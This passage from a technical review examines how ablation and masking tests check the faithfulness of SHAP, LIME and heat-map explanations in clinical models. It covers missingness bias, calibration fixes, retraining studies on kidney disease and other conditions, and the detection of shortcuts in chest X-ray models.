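A value of zero doesn't prove that masking is harmless, because equal numbers of predictions may have changed in each direction. A positive value can also be partly legitimate, because "healthy" is a reasonable answer when the black squares cover the tumour. The measure is therefore most informative when the analyst masks only regions that should not matter to the diagnosis.

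Jain and colleagues also showed that missingness bias can make an ablation test useless. They removed the top-ranked regions from each photograph according to four rankings: LIME's ranking for ResNet-50, its ranking for a copy trained with another random seed, its ranking for a different type of network, and a random order. ResNet-50's predictions changed at about the same rate with all four. LIME's explanations also depended on the replacement colour. Across eight colours, its top-ranked regions agreed hardly more than random lists would.

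The other network was a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and can run with some of them missing. When the team dropped patches instead of blacking them out, the test worked as intended, and dropping them in the order of the network's own LIME ranking changed its predictions fastest. The advantage comes from dropping the patches, since Sridhar's brain-scan model was also a vision transformer and failed with blacked-out patches.

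Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, explain why a model's outputs for inputs unlike its training data are a poor basis for an explanation. Suppose a classifier learns to label single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, the analyst replaces the word with a mask symbol that never occurred in training. The model has not learned what to output for that symbol, so its output depends largely on its random starting weights and its designer's settings. Each word's score is the difference between the output for the word and the output for the symbol. A ward model would have the same problem if an analyst entered −1 to mark lactate as missing and no training record had used that code.

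Hase and colleagues accept that the change in output is a fact about the trained model, but they object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. This framing seems right, because a masking test on strange inputs does measure the model's reliance on a feature, but under conditions that nobody asked about.

### Training with gaps and correcting the output

One solution is to show the model incomplete inputs during training. Hase's group added a masked copy of every text to the training data of BERT, an older language model. Its accuracy on masked texts rose by up to 22.9 percentage points, while its accuracy on intact texts fell by 0.7 points on average. Comprehensiveness scores fell, in one case by 24 points, so the gaps themselves had probably caused part of the effect measured in the ordinary models. After Jain's team retrained ResNet-50 on images with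 half the patches missing, the ablation test distinguished the model's LIME ranking from a random one.

The choice of replacement matters less after such training. In models without it, Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing the same random words. Blocking the model's attention to the words, or inserting BERT's own mask symbol, lowered accuracy the least. Averaging over likely substitute words from a language model often gave accuracy more than ten points lower than the best method, even though it sounds more realistic. Realistic-looking replacements therefore need testing too.

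Retraining a model on data with gaps produces a new model, whose explanations describe the hospital's model only if the hospital switches to it. Sridhar and colleagues propose MCal, which leaves the original model unchanged and corrects its outputs.

1. Mask random parts of many inputs and record the model's raw outputs z, one number per class.
2. Compute corrected outputs Wz + b, where W is a matrix and b a list of constants.
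3. Choose W and b so that the corrected prediction for each masked input matches the model's original prediction for the intact one.
4. Repeat for each level of masking, such as 10% or 20% of the input, because the bias changes with the amount removed.

With two classes, each correction has only six adjustable numbers. The fitting problem is convex, so a standard search can't get stuck at an inferior solution.

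Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical datasets. Three contained images (brain scans, chest X-rays and breast tissue), two contained medical exam questions, and three were tables of patient data, on which they trained boosted trees. On one image dataset, the bias fell from 0.170 to 0.009, and on one table from 0.102 to 0.00002. MCal often did better than retraining, although retraining gave the lowest bias on the brain scans. With a single correction for all levels of masking, MCal usually did worse than retraining. The corrected models were about as accurate as the originals or slightly more accurate.

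XGBoost, the software for the boosted trees, accepts missing values directly, so an ablation test could mask laboratory values by marking them as missing. On two of the three tables, though, leaving gaps for XGBoost to handle made the bias worse than filling them with averages did.

On the brain scans, SHAP and LIME rankings had better sufficiency scores after the correction, but even a random ranking's score might have improved. Sufficiency measures whether a mostly masked input keeps its original prediction, and MCal trains the corrected model to keep it. The corrected model also differs slightly from the one in use, so an explanation of its behaviour on masked inputs may not match an explanation of the original model's.

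MCal needs the model's raw outputs, which some commercial systems don't provide, and it can overfit when there are many classes. It also learns to predict "tumour" for scans in which the mask has hidden the tumour. A correction with so few parameters can adjust the balance between classes but can't restore evidence that the mask removed.

### Two frames or all of them

The result of an ablation test can also depend on how much the analyst removes. Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, studied models that use ultrasound video to estimate ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. They tested heat maps, which highlight regions of an image, rather than SHAP or LIME. One model was a transformer, with a map based on its attention weights, and the other was a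 convolutional network, with a Grad-CAM map, which uses gradients in one of the network's late layers.

Researchers usually judge such maps by how much of the highlighted region lies inside an expert's tracing of the ventricle. They compare this overlap with the overlap expected by chance, which they take to be the ventricle's share of the image area. Han and Kim instead measured chance overlap by scoring random maps the same way. Chance overlap was 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children, whose ventricles fill less of the image.

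To measure reliance, they replaced the ventricle with pixels drawn from elsewhere in the ultrasound image, since a black hole would be a signal in itself. They then did the same to a control region of equal size and computed, for each patient,

u = |change after replacing the ventricle| − |change after replacing the control region|.

They also replaced the part of the highlighted region outside the ventricle, in case it contained something useful that the expert's tracing left out.

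| | Transformer, adults | Convolutional network, adults | Convolutional network, children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the ventricle, relative to chance | 3.55 | 4.20 | 4.71 |
| Effect of replacing the ventricle, relative to the control region | 2.0 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| Patients for whom neither the ventricle nor the highlighted region mattered | 62% | 13% | 17% |
| AUROC of overlap for finding patients whose prediction depends on the ventricle | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

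In adults, the two models' overlap scores differ by 18%, but their dependence on the ventricle differs by a factor of three. The convolutional network has a higher overlap score in children than in adults but depends less on the ventricle. For the transformer, a high overlap score is almost no help in determining whether the prediction for that patient depended on the ventricle, since an AUROC of 0.52 is close to chance. Overlap measures plausibility, because it is calculated by comparing the map with an expert's drawing, without running the model on an altered image.

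The maps rarely highlighted anything important outside the tracing. The highlighted region mattered to the prediction, and the ventricle did not, for only 3.3% of the transformer's patients and 4.8% of the convolutional network's adult patients.

Ablating a feature in only part of the input can make it look unimportant, because the model can recover the information from the rest. Experts trace the ventricle in only two of the 32 frames, so the obvious test is to replace it in those two. When Han and Kim did this, the prediction moved by 0.0173 on average, against 0.0182 for the control region, and for 95% of patients neither the ventricle nor the highlighted region mattered. From this result alone, they would have concluded that the model ignores the ventricle. Replacing it in all the frames showed that the model had recovered the information from the other 30.

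This is also redundancy, but across time rather than columns. The same mistake is easy to make with a ward model that receives both the latest heart rate and its trend.

In Han and Kim's test, a model could seem not to use the ventricle because it infers the ventricle's shape from the muscle around it. The study also can't show that transformers in general depend less on the ventricle, because its two models differ in accuracy as well as design (average errors were 6.82 for the transformer and 4.69 for the convolutional network).

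### Controls for an ablation test

A fall in the model's output is hard to interpret without knowing how far the output falls when something else of the same size is removed. For tabular data, a group of three kidney tests should be compared with many random groups of three other inputs, excluding those closely related to the kidney tests, such as urine output. Han and Kim subtract the control effect for each patient, which removes the part of the change that would occur whenever that much input is missing.

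An explanation meant to identify the best short list of inputs needs a harder comparison, such as a direct search for that list. Hase and colleagues tried random sets of words and kept the set with the best sufficiency score, using about as many model runs as LIME. This search scored better than LIME in nine of ten comparisons. The result shows that a good sufficiency score can be easy to obtain, but it doesn't prove that LIME's rankings are unfaithful, because the search optimises the score directly and LIME doesn't.

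The replacement values should also vary, with at least one set that ignores the links between inputs and another that respects them. Zhao's team compared Shapley rankings with one-at-a-time rankings in 27 runs on real forecasting data. The Shapley ranking did better in 26 runs when they filled deleted values with averages, but in only 11 when they filled them with values predicted from the remaining data. If the conclusion changes with the replacement, the paper should give both results.

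Random replacements also add noise, which repeated draws can measure. Han and Kim ran two independent batches of three draws for each patient. If A and B are a patient's average results in the two batches, the reliability of the combined measurement is

λ = Cov(A, B) / Var((A + B)/2),

where the covariance and variance are taken across patients. A value of 1 means that the differences between patients contain no noise from the draws. Their values ranged from 0.90 to 0.98. If the two batches correlated at only 0.5 and varied equally, λ would be 0.67, and sorting patients into those who depend on a region and those who don't would produce many errors. High reliability doesn't make the design right, since a test that masks too few frames can repeat its wrong answer perfectly.

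Every reported change should have a confidence interval. Suppose that masking the kidney tests lowers the predicted risk by an average of 0.031 in 400 patients, and masking random groups lowers it by 0.024, a difference of 0.007. If this difference has a standard deviation of 0.08 across patients, its standard error is 0.08/√400 = 0.004, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.001 to 0.015. The data are compatible both with no special effect of the kidney tests and with an effect about twice as large as the observed 0.007.

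A ward model produces many scores per patient, so the analyst should compute the interval by resampling patients. Resampling individual observations would make the interval too narrow. In a remove-and-retrain test, the interval must also cover the variation between training runs, because even models trained on identical inputs differ in accuracy when their seeds differ.

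## Clinical studies that set attribution scores against ablation

Clinical researchers have compared attribution scores with ablation both by retraining the model without an input and by masking inputs in the trained model. The two tests measure different things, so an input can pass one and fail the other even when both results are correct.

### Chronic kidney disease in 400 records

*Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification* (Yang and Zhao, 2026) re-analysed a public dataset of 400 people, 250 of whom had chronic kidney disease. The dataset has 24 inputs, including blood and urine tests, age, blood pressure, and yes/no entries such as hypertension and diabetes. An earlier paper had reported accuracies of 0.983 and 0.992 on these data. Yang and Zhao wanted to know whether accuracy stays that high when no information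 from the test patients leaks into training, and where the high accuracy comes from.

They set aside 120 records and used the other 280 for five-fold cross-validation, which splits the records into five parts and tests the model on each part after training it on the other four. They ran this three times, which gave 15 test folds of 56 records, or 840 predictions. They explained an Extra Trees model, an ensemble similar to a random forest. With all 24 inputs, its accuracy was 0.990, which corresponds to eight errors in the 840 predictions.

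For the ablation, the researchers removed one input at a time, repeated the whole training procedure and compared accuracies on the same folds. To rank the inputs by SHAP, they trained the model once on 280 records and explained its predictions for the other 120.

Hypertension had the highest mean absolute SHAP score, 0.099, followed by albumin in the urine at 0.091. Yet retraining without hypertension lowered accuracy by only 0.0012, or one extra error in 840 predictions. Removing the specific gravity of the urine (a measure of its concentration), which SHAP ranked fourth, lowered accuracy more than removing any other single feature did, by 0.0238, or 20 extra errors.

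These results are compatible. According to SHAP, the hypertension entry shifted the trained model's predicted probability by about ten percentage points on average. The retrained models could presumably get much of the same information from diabetes and the laboratory tests. Accuracy this close to 100% is also an insensitive measure, because a predicted probability can fall from 0.95 to 0.75 without producing an error. The comparison doesn't show whether hypertension's SHAP score is faithful. To test that, Yang and Zhao would have had to change the entry and rerun the same trained model.

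They report that no single removal stood out from fold-to-fold variation, since the range of differences across the folds included zero for all 24 inputs. This standard is strict because the average over 15 folds varies less than the result from any one fold. For specific gravity, the range ran from −0.077 to exactly zero, which suggests that removing it didn't raise accuracy in any fold. The loss is probably real in these data, although the folds overlap and it was the largest of 24 results.

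Removing groups of inputs had much clearer effects.

| Inputs removed | Inputs left | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| Creatinine and urea | 22 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Five blood fields (haemoglobin, cell counts and similar) | 19 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Six urine tests | 18 | 0.956 | 0.996 |
| All 13 of the above | 11 | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| Creatinine, urea and the six urine tests | 16 | 0.958 | 0.992 |
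| The top eight by SHAP | 16 | 0.907 | 0.986 |

The separate losses from removing each of the three clinical groups add up to about 0.033, but removing all 13 inputs together produced a loss of 0.099, three times as much. The range of changes across the folds for this combined removal was entirely below zero. Each group can largely substitute for the others, so even removing whole groups one at a time would have underestimated how much the model depends on this kind of information.

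The last two rows are the study's best evidence for the SHAP ranking, because they compare removals of the same size. Removing SHAP's top eight inputs lowered performance by 0.083, while removing the eight kidney and urine tests lowered it by 0.032. SHAP's list includes hypertension, diabetes, appetite and swollen feet as well as urine and blood results, so removing it probably leaves fewer inputs that can stand in for the missing ones. Yang and Zhao didn't test random sets of eight, which would have shown how unusual a loss of 0.083 is.

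They also found that people with kidney disease lacked 3.6 of the 24 values on average, while people without it lacked 0.7. Models given only 24 indicators of whether each value was missing reached an AUROC of 0.85 (logistic regression) and 0.88 (Extra Trees). Filling the gaps with estimates doesn't necessarily remove this signal. For example, the appearance of the red blood cells was missing for 57% of people with the disease and 6% of those without it. A SHAP score for that column, or a drop in performance after removing it, may partly reflect whether anyone did the test.

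Dropping the incomplete records doesn't solve the problem. Only 158 people had complete records, and 43 of them had kidney disease. On the training portion of this subset, eight of the 27 combinations of model and preprocessing made no errors in cross-validation. Yang and Zhao treat these perfect scores as a product of a small, unusually easy sample.

The group removals mainly help explain the near-perfect accuracy. Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease partly from creatinine and albumin, so a model with these inputs has nearly been given the diagnosis. A model using only seven inputs that could plausibly come before a diagnosis, such as age, blood pressure and diabetes, had an accuracy of 0.84, compared with about 0.63 for labelling everyone as diseased. The 0.84 is probably a better guide than the near-perfect accuracy to how such a model might do before anyone suspects kidney disease,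 although the records have no dates to confirm which measurements came first.

### Ventricular tachycardia and post-COVID function

In an older study, *Interpretable Clinical Decision-Making Application for Etiological Diagnosis of Ventricular Tachycardia*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) reached a more reassuring conclusion from a similar test. They used data from 1,305 patients with ventricular tachycardia, an abnormally fast heart rhythm, at a Beijing hospital. Their boosted trees sorted patients by cause into three groups, with an F1 score of 0.884: ischaemic heart disease, other structural heart disease, and no structural disease. They removed the 20 inputs that SHAP ranked highest, apparently one at a time, and retrained the model after each removal.

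When Wang and colleagues removed angina, the input SHAP ranked first, the F1 score fell to 0.830 and the share of patients classified correctly fell from 0.885 to 0.829, or about one more misdiagnosed patient in every 18. Angina is chest pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart muscle, so it points directly to one of the three diagnoses, and the other inputs apparently couldn't replace it. The other 19 removals left F1 scores between 0.860 and 0.886. Wang and colleagues found only small changes and concluded that the model still predicts well without any particular input, which is fair for those 19 inputs but not for angina.

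Apart from the top-ranked input, an input's SHAP rank had little relation to how much the F1 score fell when it was removed. Removing an input ranked second to tenth lowered the score by 0.009 on average, compared with 0.015 for an input ranked eleventh to twentieth. Removing age, which ranked second, lowered it by 0.005, while removing a measurement of blood flow at the aortic valve, which ranked fifteenth, lowered it by 0.024.

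The paper gives no confidence intervals, so a reader can't tell which of these differences are real. Even if all 1,305 patients contributed to the result, the standard error of a proportion of 0.885 would be about 0.009. Comparing models on the same patients would reduce the noise, but the paper doesn't report paired differences. The tuning may also have favored the full model, because the team chose the settings with every input present and kept them fixed during the ablation. This could explain why 19 of the 20 retrained models scored slightly lower.

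Daza-Arana, Liscano and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sarcopenia*, used far fewer patients but reported their uncertainty. They studied 130 Colombian adults with lasting symptoms after COVID-19, 91 of whom had some limitation in daily functioning, and expected grip strength to be a useful marker of that limitation. Their logistic regression used eight inputs chosen in advance. They computed SHAP scores for patients left out of training, repeated the ranking on 200 resampled datasets, and then retrained the model without each input in turn. The full model's AUROC was 0.728.

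| Input | Mean absolute SHAP score | Resamples in which it ranked first | Loss of AUROC without it (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | 0.402 | 54% | 0.046 (−0.001 to 0.094) |
| Hospital stay during the infection | 0.320 | 26% | 0.035 (−0.013 to 0.082) |
| Sleep quality | 0.291 | 16% | 0.020 (−0.011 to 0.053) |
| Grip strength | 0.121 | 0.5% | −0.010 (−0.028 to 0.007) |

The three largest losses follow the SHAP order, but the interval includes zero for all eight inputs. Daza-Arana and colleagues therefore treat the ablation as a consistency check, not a significance test. This is the right reading for 130 patients, since they calculated that a model with eight inputs needed at least 566. The agreement between SHAP and ablation is also less impressive than it would be for boosted trees, because a logistic regression has no interactions on the log-odds scale and these inputs were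 only moderately correlated. The strongest correlation they mention between two possible symptoms of the condition was 0.58, for fatigue and poor sleep.

Both estimates are small, but their intervals support different conclusions. The interval for fatigue only just includes zero and extends to 0.094, so fatigue may matter a great deal. The interval for grip strength ends at 0.007, so grip strength probably adds very little to the other seven inputs in this cohort. SHAP's ranking of grip strength was much less certain, with an interval from second place to eighth.

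SHAP and ablation both ranked hospital stay second, but the direction of its effect was unexpected. Of the people without functional limitations, 54% had stayed in hospital during the infection, compared with 26% of those with limitations. Daza-Arana and colleagues suspect that this reflects how patients came to be diagnosed or referred. The agreement between the two methods suggests that hospital stay helps to predict the outcome in these data, but it isn't evidence that a hospital stay protects against functional limitations.

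### Lupus proteins, falls and simulated heart recordings

With more patients, retraining can detect small losses. In the lupus study described earlier, Hocaoǧlu and colleagues had protein measurements from 44,173 people, of whom 383 had lupus. Removing SCARB2 lowered the model's result by 0.024, about half the standard deviation of the full model's result across five folds (0.05). But the standard deviation of the loss was 0.003, because each fold compared two models on the same people. Removing the next protein, SOD2, caused a loss of 0.021 with a standard deviation of 0.007. The two after it, CD302 and GGT5, each caused a loss of 0.011 with the same standard deviation, so their order is much less certain.

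Gain, the split-based measure behind eCARTv5's plot, ranked a different protein first and shared only half of its top 20 with SHAP, so the retraining result gives some support to SHAP's choice of SCARB2. However, when retraining, the team left out only proteins that had already ranked highly by some measure, so the test can show that a protein was overrated but can't find an important one that no measure ranked highly.

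The model's AUROC was 0.98 for lupus patients who reported taking drugs that act on the immune system and 0.82 for those who didn't, so some of the leading proteins may reflect the treatment or a more active disease. A high SHAP score and a loss of performance after retraining would be consistent with either explanation. Hocaoǧlu and colleagues say that ruling out an effect of the drugs will require measurements taken before treatment.

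A 2026 study of falls used SHAP to find inputs that the model could do without. The researchers dropped 304 of 409 features and refitted the model. The two models had C-indices of 0.722 and 0.713 (the C-index extends the AUROC to the time until an event). The small difference suggests that about three-quarters of the features were dispensable. Because the researchers dropped them together, no excluded feature could have made up for the loss of another. The result doesn't establish that SHAP was needed to choose the features. When hundreds of features overlap, many random selections of 105 might do nearly as well, so the SHAP-selected model should be compared with models refitted on such selections.

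Simulated patients remove some of these uncertainties but introduce a more basic limitation. *Explainable and High-Performance ECG-Informed Machine Learning and Deep Learning Framework* (Aladhadh, 2026) combined SHAP with ablation to study cardiovascular risk in 30,000 artificial records. A program drew age, blood pressure, cholesterol and electrocardiogram (ECG) measurements from published distributions, used a formula to calculate a risk score from these values, and labelled the 8% of records above a cut-off as high-risk.

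The designer of such a dataset knows the formula's coefficients and can check both SHAP and ablation against them, which is impossible with real patients. But an ECG measurement is important in these records because Aladhadh gave it a coefficient. Ablation can therefore show how well a model recovers the formula, but not whether ECG measurements improve predictions for real people.

Simulated inputs can also be redundant. The program uses a standard formula to correct the QT interval, a duration read from the ECG, for heart rate, and the records contain the original interval, the heart rate and the corrected interval. A retrained model could approximately recompute the corrected interval from the other two values, so removing only the corrected interval should barely reduce performance, however large its coefficient. The records have no missing values, so the problem that Yang and Zhao found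 can't arise.

### Nine masking comparisons on hospital records

Fan and colleagues used masking to test directly whether a score is faithful to the model it explains, which none of these retraining results shows. They trained three types of neural network on the MIMIC-IV hospital records to predict each of three outcomes: death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. This gave nine model-task pairs. They scored each explanation method by the combined measure of comprehensiveness and sufficiency described earlier.

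Besides SHAP and LIME, the researchers tested integrated gradients, a method for neural networks. It starts from a baseline record, moves towards the patient's record in small steps and adds up how strongly the output responds to each input along the way. Like SHAP scores, the results sum to the difference between the patient's prediction and the baseline prediction. The last column below gives the probability of at least as many wins as observed if each comparison were an independent coin toss.

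| Comparison | Wins | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP over a random ranking | 9 of 9 | 0.002 |
| LIME over a random ranking | 6 of 9 | 0.25 |
| SHAP over LIME | 7 of 9 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients over SHAP | 7 of 9 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients over LIME | 9 of 9 | 0.002 |

SHAP clearly identified inputs that these networks relied on. LIME beat a random ranking in six of the nine pairs and did worse in three, a result that could be due to chance. The advantage of integrated gradients over SHAP is plausible but uncertain. The nine pairs share patients and model designs, so they provide less evidence than nine independent comparisons would, and a count of wins doesn't show how large each difference was.

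LIME's poor result may be partly due to its settings, as Fan's team used 200 altered samples per explanation. More samples might help but would increase the running time, which the team estimated at 64 hours for LIME and 300 hours for KernelSHAP on the full set of mortality predictions. Integrated gradients was 36% faster than LIME.

In the six pairs whose networks use attention, a method that combines attention weights with gradients did better still. It beat SHAP in five pairs and integrated gradients in four, and ran about 15 times as fast as integrated gradients. One of its two losses to integrated gradients was on the transformer for length of stay, which was only 24% accurate, while the other two networks reached about 58%. Fan and colleagues suggest poor training as the reason.

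They recommend against SHAP and LIME for deep clinical models. The faithfulness results and running times support this advice for neural networks and large cohorts. The advice doesn't extend to boosted trees, which have no useful gradients and for which TreeSHAP is fast.

### Masking words in triage notes

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) compared LIME and KernelSHAP against masking one word at a time. The models are language models that read a text and return a probability for each permitted answer, without generating text. One task was to sort emergency patients into immediate, urgent and non-urgent cases.

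A program generated the 300 patient descriptions. Each contained neutral background and one or two sentences that determined the correct answer, such as one giving a blood pressure of 68/40. A third of the descriptions also had an alarming but irrelevant sentence, such as one saying that the family was extremely worried. Delaunay therefore knew which words should matter.

The table gives results for the smallest model (0.8 billion parameters). The last two columns compare the top-ranked words with the sentences the program had planted, and cover only descriptions the model classified correctly.

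| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Top words in decisive sentences | Top words in the alarming sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-word deletion | 0.433 | 0.059 | 55% | 16% |
| LIME | 0.464 | −0.022 | 50% | 13% |
| KernelSHAP | 0.453 | −0.065 | 48% | 14% |
| Random order | 0.056 | 0.393 | 33% | 26% |

All three methods did far better than a random order on both masking measures. The negative sufficiency scores mean the model was more confident when given only the top-ranked words than when given the whole description. The difference in comprehensiveness between LIME and KernelSHAP is small and reversed on some other tests, so these results don't establish that either is more faithful.

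LIME performed much better here than in Fan's benchmark. The texts were short, deleting a word leaves a fairly natural sentence, and Delaunay's KernelSHAP used up to 512 coalitions per text. The explanations still weren't fully stable. On ten texts, the correlation between rankings from 512 and 1,024 coalitions was 0.84 for KernelSHAP and 0.79 for LIME.

Single-word deletion did worst of the three methods on the masking measures, but it placed the most top-ranked words in the decisive sentences. The column for decisive sentences measures plausibility, much like Brankovic and colleagues' comparison with ward alerts. The model classified only 64% of the descriptions correctly, so it had not fully learned which sentences should matter. A faithful explanation could therefore include words from other sentences.

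One patient description shows how ablation and KernelSHAP differ. The patient has been having a seizure for over five minutes and also has very low blood pressure with cold, clammy skin. The model gives a probability of 0.97 that she needs immediate care. Deleting "seizing" lowers this by 0.20, but deleting "emergency", from the phrase "emergency department", lowers it by only 0.03. KernelSHAP gives "emergency" a score of 0.22, nearly as much as the 0.27 for "seizing". Unlike deleting a single word, KernelSHAP also counts what the word adds when most of the description is missing. The score for "emergency" could therefore accurately summarize how the model responds to fragments of the text, even though a nurse might call it absurd.

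The method of removal also affected the scores. When Delaunay replaced words with a mask placeholder instead of deleting them, the comprehensiveness of a random ranking rose from 0.056 to 0.111, while LIME's fell from 0.464 to 0.406. The placeholder probably disturbed the predictions, which made good and bad rankings harder to tell apart.

In his most informative test, Delaunay told each model to classify a routine note as immediate if it contained certain code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt". He kept only the cases in which the model followed this rule, so he knew which words its output depended on. The table shows the share of code words that each method placed at the top of its list, averaged over four models.

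| Rule | Single-word deletion | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code word triggers the answer | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Either of two words is enough | 71% | 89% | 100% |
| Any of three words is enough | 64% | 57% | 100% |
| Both of two words are necessary | 100% | 98% | 100% |

Single-word deletion missed code words when another word could trigger the same answer. KernelSHAP found every code word because some of its coalitions leave out all the alternatives. This test is stronger evidence than the triage results because it compares the scores with a known dependence of the model rather than relying on masking measures. However, the test covers 22 to 28 evaluations per rule, and a code word is a much cleaner signal than a set of correlated vital signs.

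Because KernelSHAP gives two words equal credit whether they are alternatives or both necessary, Delaunay also computed interaction scores for pairs of words. These identified the "either of two" rule in 82% of cases on the probability scale and 100% on the log-odds scale, and the "any of three" rule in 57% and 89%. When one word already brings the probability close to 1, a second word can barely raise it, but can still add to the log-odds. An analyst looking for redundant inputs in a very confident model should probably use log-odds.

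### Reading a small drop

In three of the retraining studies, removing a single feature usually reduced performance only slightly, but the three teams interpreted this differently. Wang and colleagues took it as a sign of a robust model, Hocaoǧlu and colleagues inferred that good predictions need a broad set of proteins, and Yang and Zhao said they couldn't distinguish the losses from noise. Only Yang and Zhao also removed whole clinical groups of features, which showed that the losses were small partly because other features could substitute for the one removed.

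The reassuring interpretation is also hard to apply in practice, because Wang's team retrained the model after each removal. A hospital that is missing a patient's angina history will run the existing model with a gap or a substitute value rather than train a new one. To find out whether that is safe, the team would have had to mask angina in the original model, and the loss could be much larger than the 0.054 they found after retraining.

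A small drop in performance is also hard to distinguish from chance in a small sample. Suppose removing an input changes whether the prediction is correct for 4% of patients, with gains and losses nearly balanced. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then about 0.2/√n for n independent test patients. With 130 patients, the 95% interval extends about 0.034 either side of the estimate, which is wider than the largest single-input loss in the kidney study. Narrowing it to 0.01 either side would take about 1,500 patients. Repeating cross-validation on the same few hundred people reduces the noise from how the data happen to be split, but not the noise from having so few patients.

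## Looking for shortcuts in medical imaging, credit and other high-stakes models

A shortcut is a signal that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the disease. Suppose most X-rays of a collapsed lung in a training set also show the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. A network can then score well by detecting drains, but it will miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

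Checking whether a model uses anything it shouldn't is much harder than confirming that it uses a feature the auditor already suspects, such as the drains. Heat maps and attribution scores have a poor record of finding shortcuts that the auditor doesn't already suspect.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

In the best-known case, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way as several published COVID-19 detectors. The positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays taken from journal figures and websites, and the negative images from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two collections therefore predicted the label perfectly.

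The networks did well on new images from the same collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The team ruled out model complexity as the cause, because simpler models generalised no better. They also ruled out positive labels on images without noted signs of disease, because the original networks did no better when only Spanish images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 counted as positive.

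To find the cause of the drop, the team used heat maps based on expected gradients, which average integrated gradients over many background images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows, the image edges and the diaphragm. The team also trained another kind of network to turn negative images into convincing positive ones and vice versa. This network changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it often added or removed the letters too.

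Neither result proves that the detectors used the letters, so the team swapped them between a positive and a negative image and ran the detector again. The log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive image. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative image's output by more than the letters did, and none lowered the positive image's output by more. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tend to appear in positive images, raised the log-odds by 6.57.

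These figures show that the detector depends on the letters and shoulders. Because they come from individual images, they don't show how much of its accuracy came from those features.

Testing at another hospital can also miss a shortcut. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in the outside images as well as in the original ones. If either is related to COVID-19 status in both sets, a model that uses it will keep its accuracy. DeGrave and colleagues therefore suspect that even some of the remaining half of the performance was unrelated to the lungs.

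### Ways to test a suspect

The swap is a form of masking in which the replacement is chosen because it favors the opposite prediction. Other forms of ablation can also test a suspected shortcut. The table shows them applied to an imaginary model that detects only drains. In its training data, 90% of patients with a collapsed lung and 10% of those without one have a drain.

| Test | Procedure | Result for the drain detector |
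|---|---|---|
| Add or remove the signal | Paint a drain into an image, or paint over an existing one, and run the same model | The prediction flips |
| Break the link | Test the same model on patients among whom drains are equally common with and without the disease | AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.50 |
| Signal only | Train a new model on nothing but the presence of a drain | AUROC is 0.90 |
| Remove and retrain | Paint over the drains in every image and train again | The new model has to find another signal |

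Only the first two tests examine the trained model. The signal-only test shows that the data contain a shortcut, but not that the model uses it. The kidney study included a signal-only test, in which models received only missing-value indicators.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* applies the signal-only test to COVID-19 X-rays, using networks that each detect one suspected cue. If a network can separate positive from negative images, its cue is a possible shortcut. Sharpness and contrast separated the classes in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

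A negative result rules out only the cue that the analyst tested. BIMCV, one of the three datasets, also supplied the positive images for DeGrave's Spanish data, and the negatives came from another collection in the same region. Networks trained on that combination still performed poorly on outside images.

Removing a signal before training can fix a model's reliance on it as well as test for it. *Causality in Explainable AI*, from CHAI, a British research hub on causality in healthcare AI, describes a brain-tumour classifier that gave the right answer for the wrong reason. ReX, an explanation tool that looks for parts of an image sufficient for the model's prediction, picked out the eyeball instead of the tumour. Researchers now often delete eyes and skulls from brain scans before training so that the model can't use them.

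All of these tests need a hypothesis, because the analyst must know what to paint over, balance or isolate. Masking random regions would eventually cover a drain, but it could not detect a cue such as sharpness, which is a property of the whole image.

### Can an explanation reveal a shortcut nobody suspects?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in training data to test whether explanations would reveal them. In one task, estimating bone age from X-rays of children's hands, they added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one age group before training a network.

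To check that the network had learned to rely on the planted signal, the researchers added the signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the class paired with the signal. They classed a model as defective if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal. This is an ablation test in reverse, because it adds a feature instead of removing one, and the study uses the resulting score as the ground truth for judging explanations.

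The study tested four gradient-based heat maps, TCAV and influence functions, but not SHAP or LIME. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines with examples. Influence functions rank training images by how much they affected a prediction.

When the analyst knew about the tag and looked at tagged hand X-rays, the heat maps worked fairly well. Their similarity to an ideal map highlighting only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But maps of normal models, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so an auditor could wrongly conclude that a normal model relied on the tag. None of the heat maps reliably revealed the blur.

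On images without the tag, three of the four methods produced maps for the defective model that only weakly resembled the normal model's maps (0.35 to 0.39). But a practitioner has no normal version of the model to compare against, and a map of an untagged image can't show a tag.

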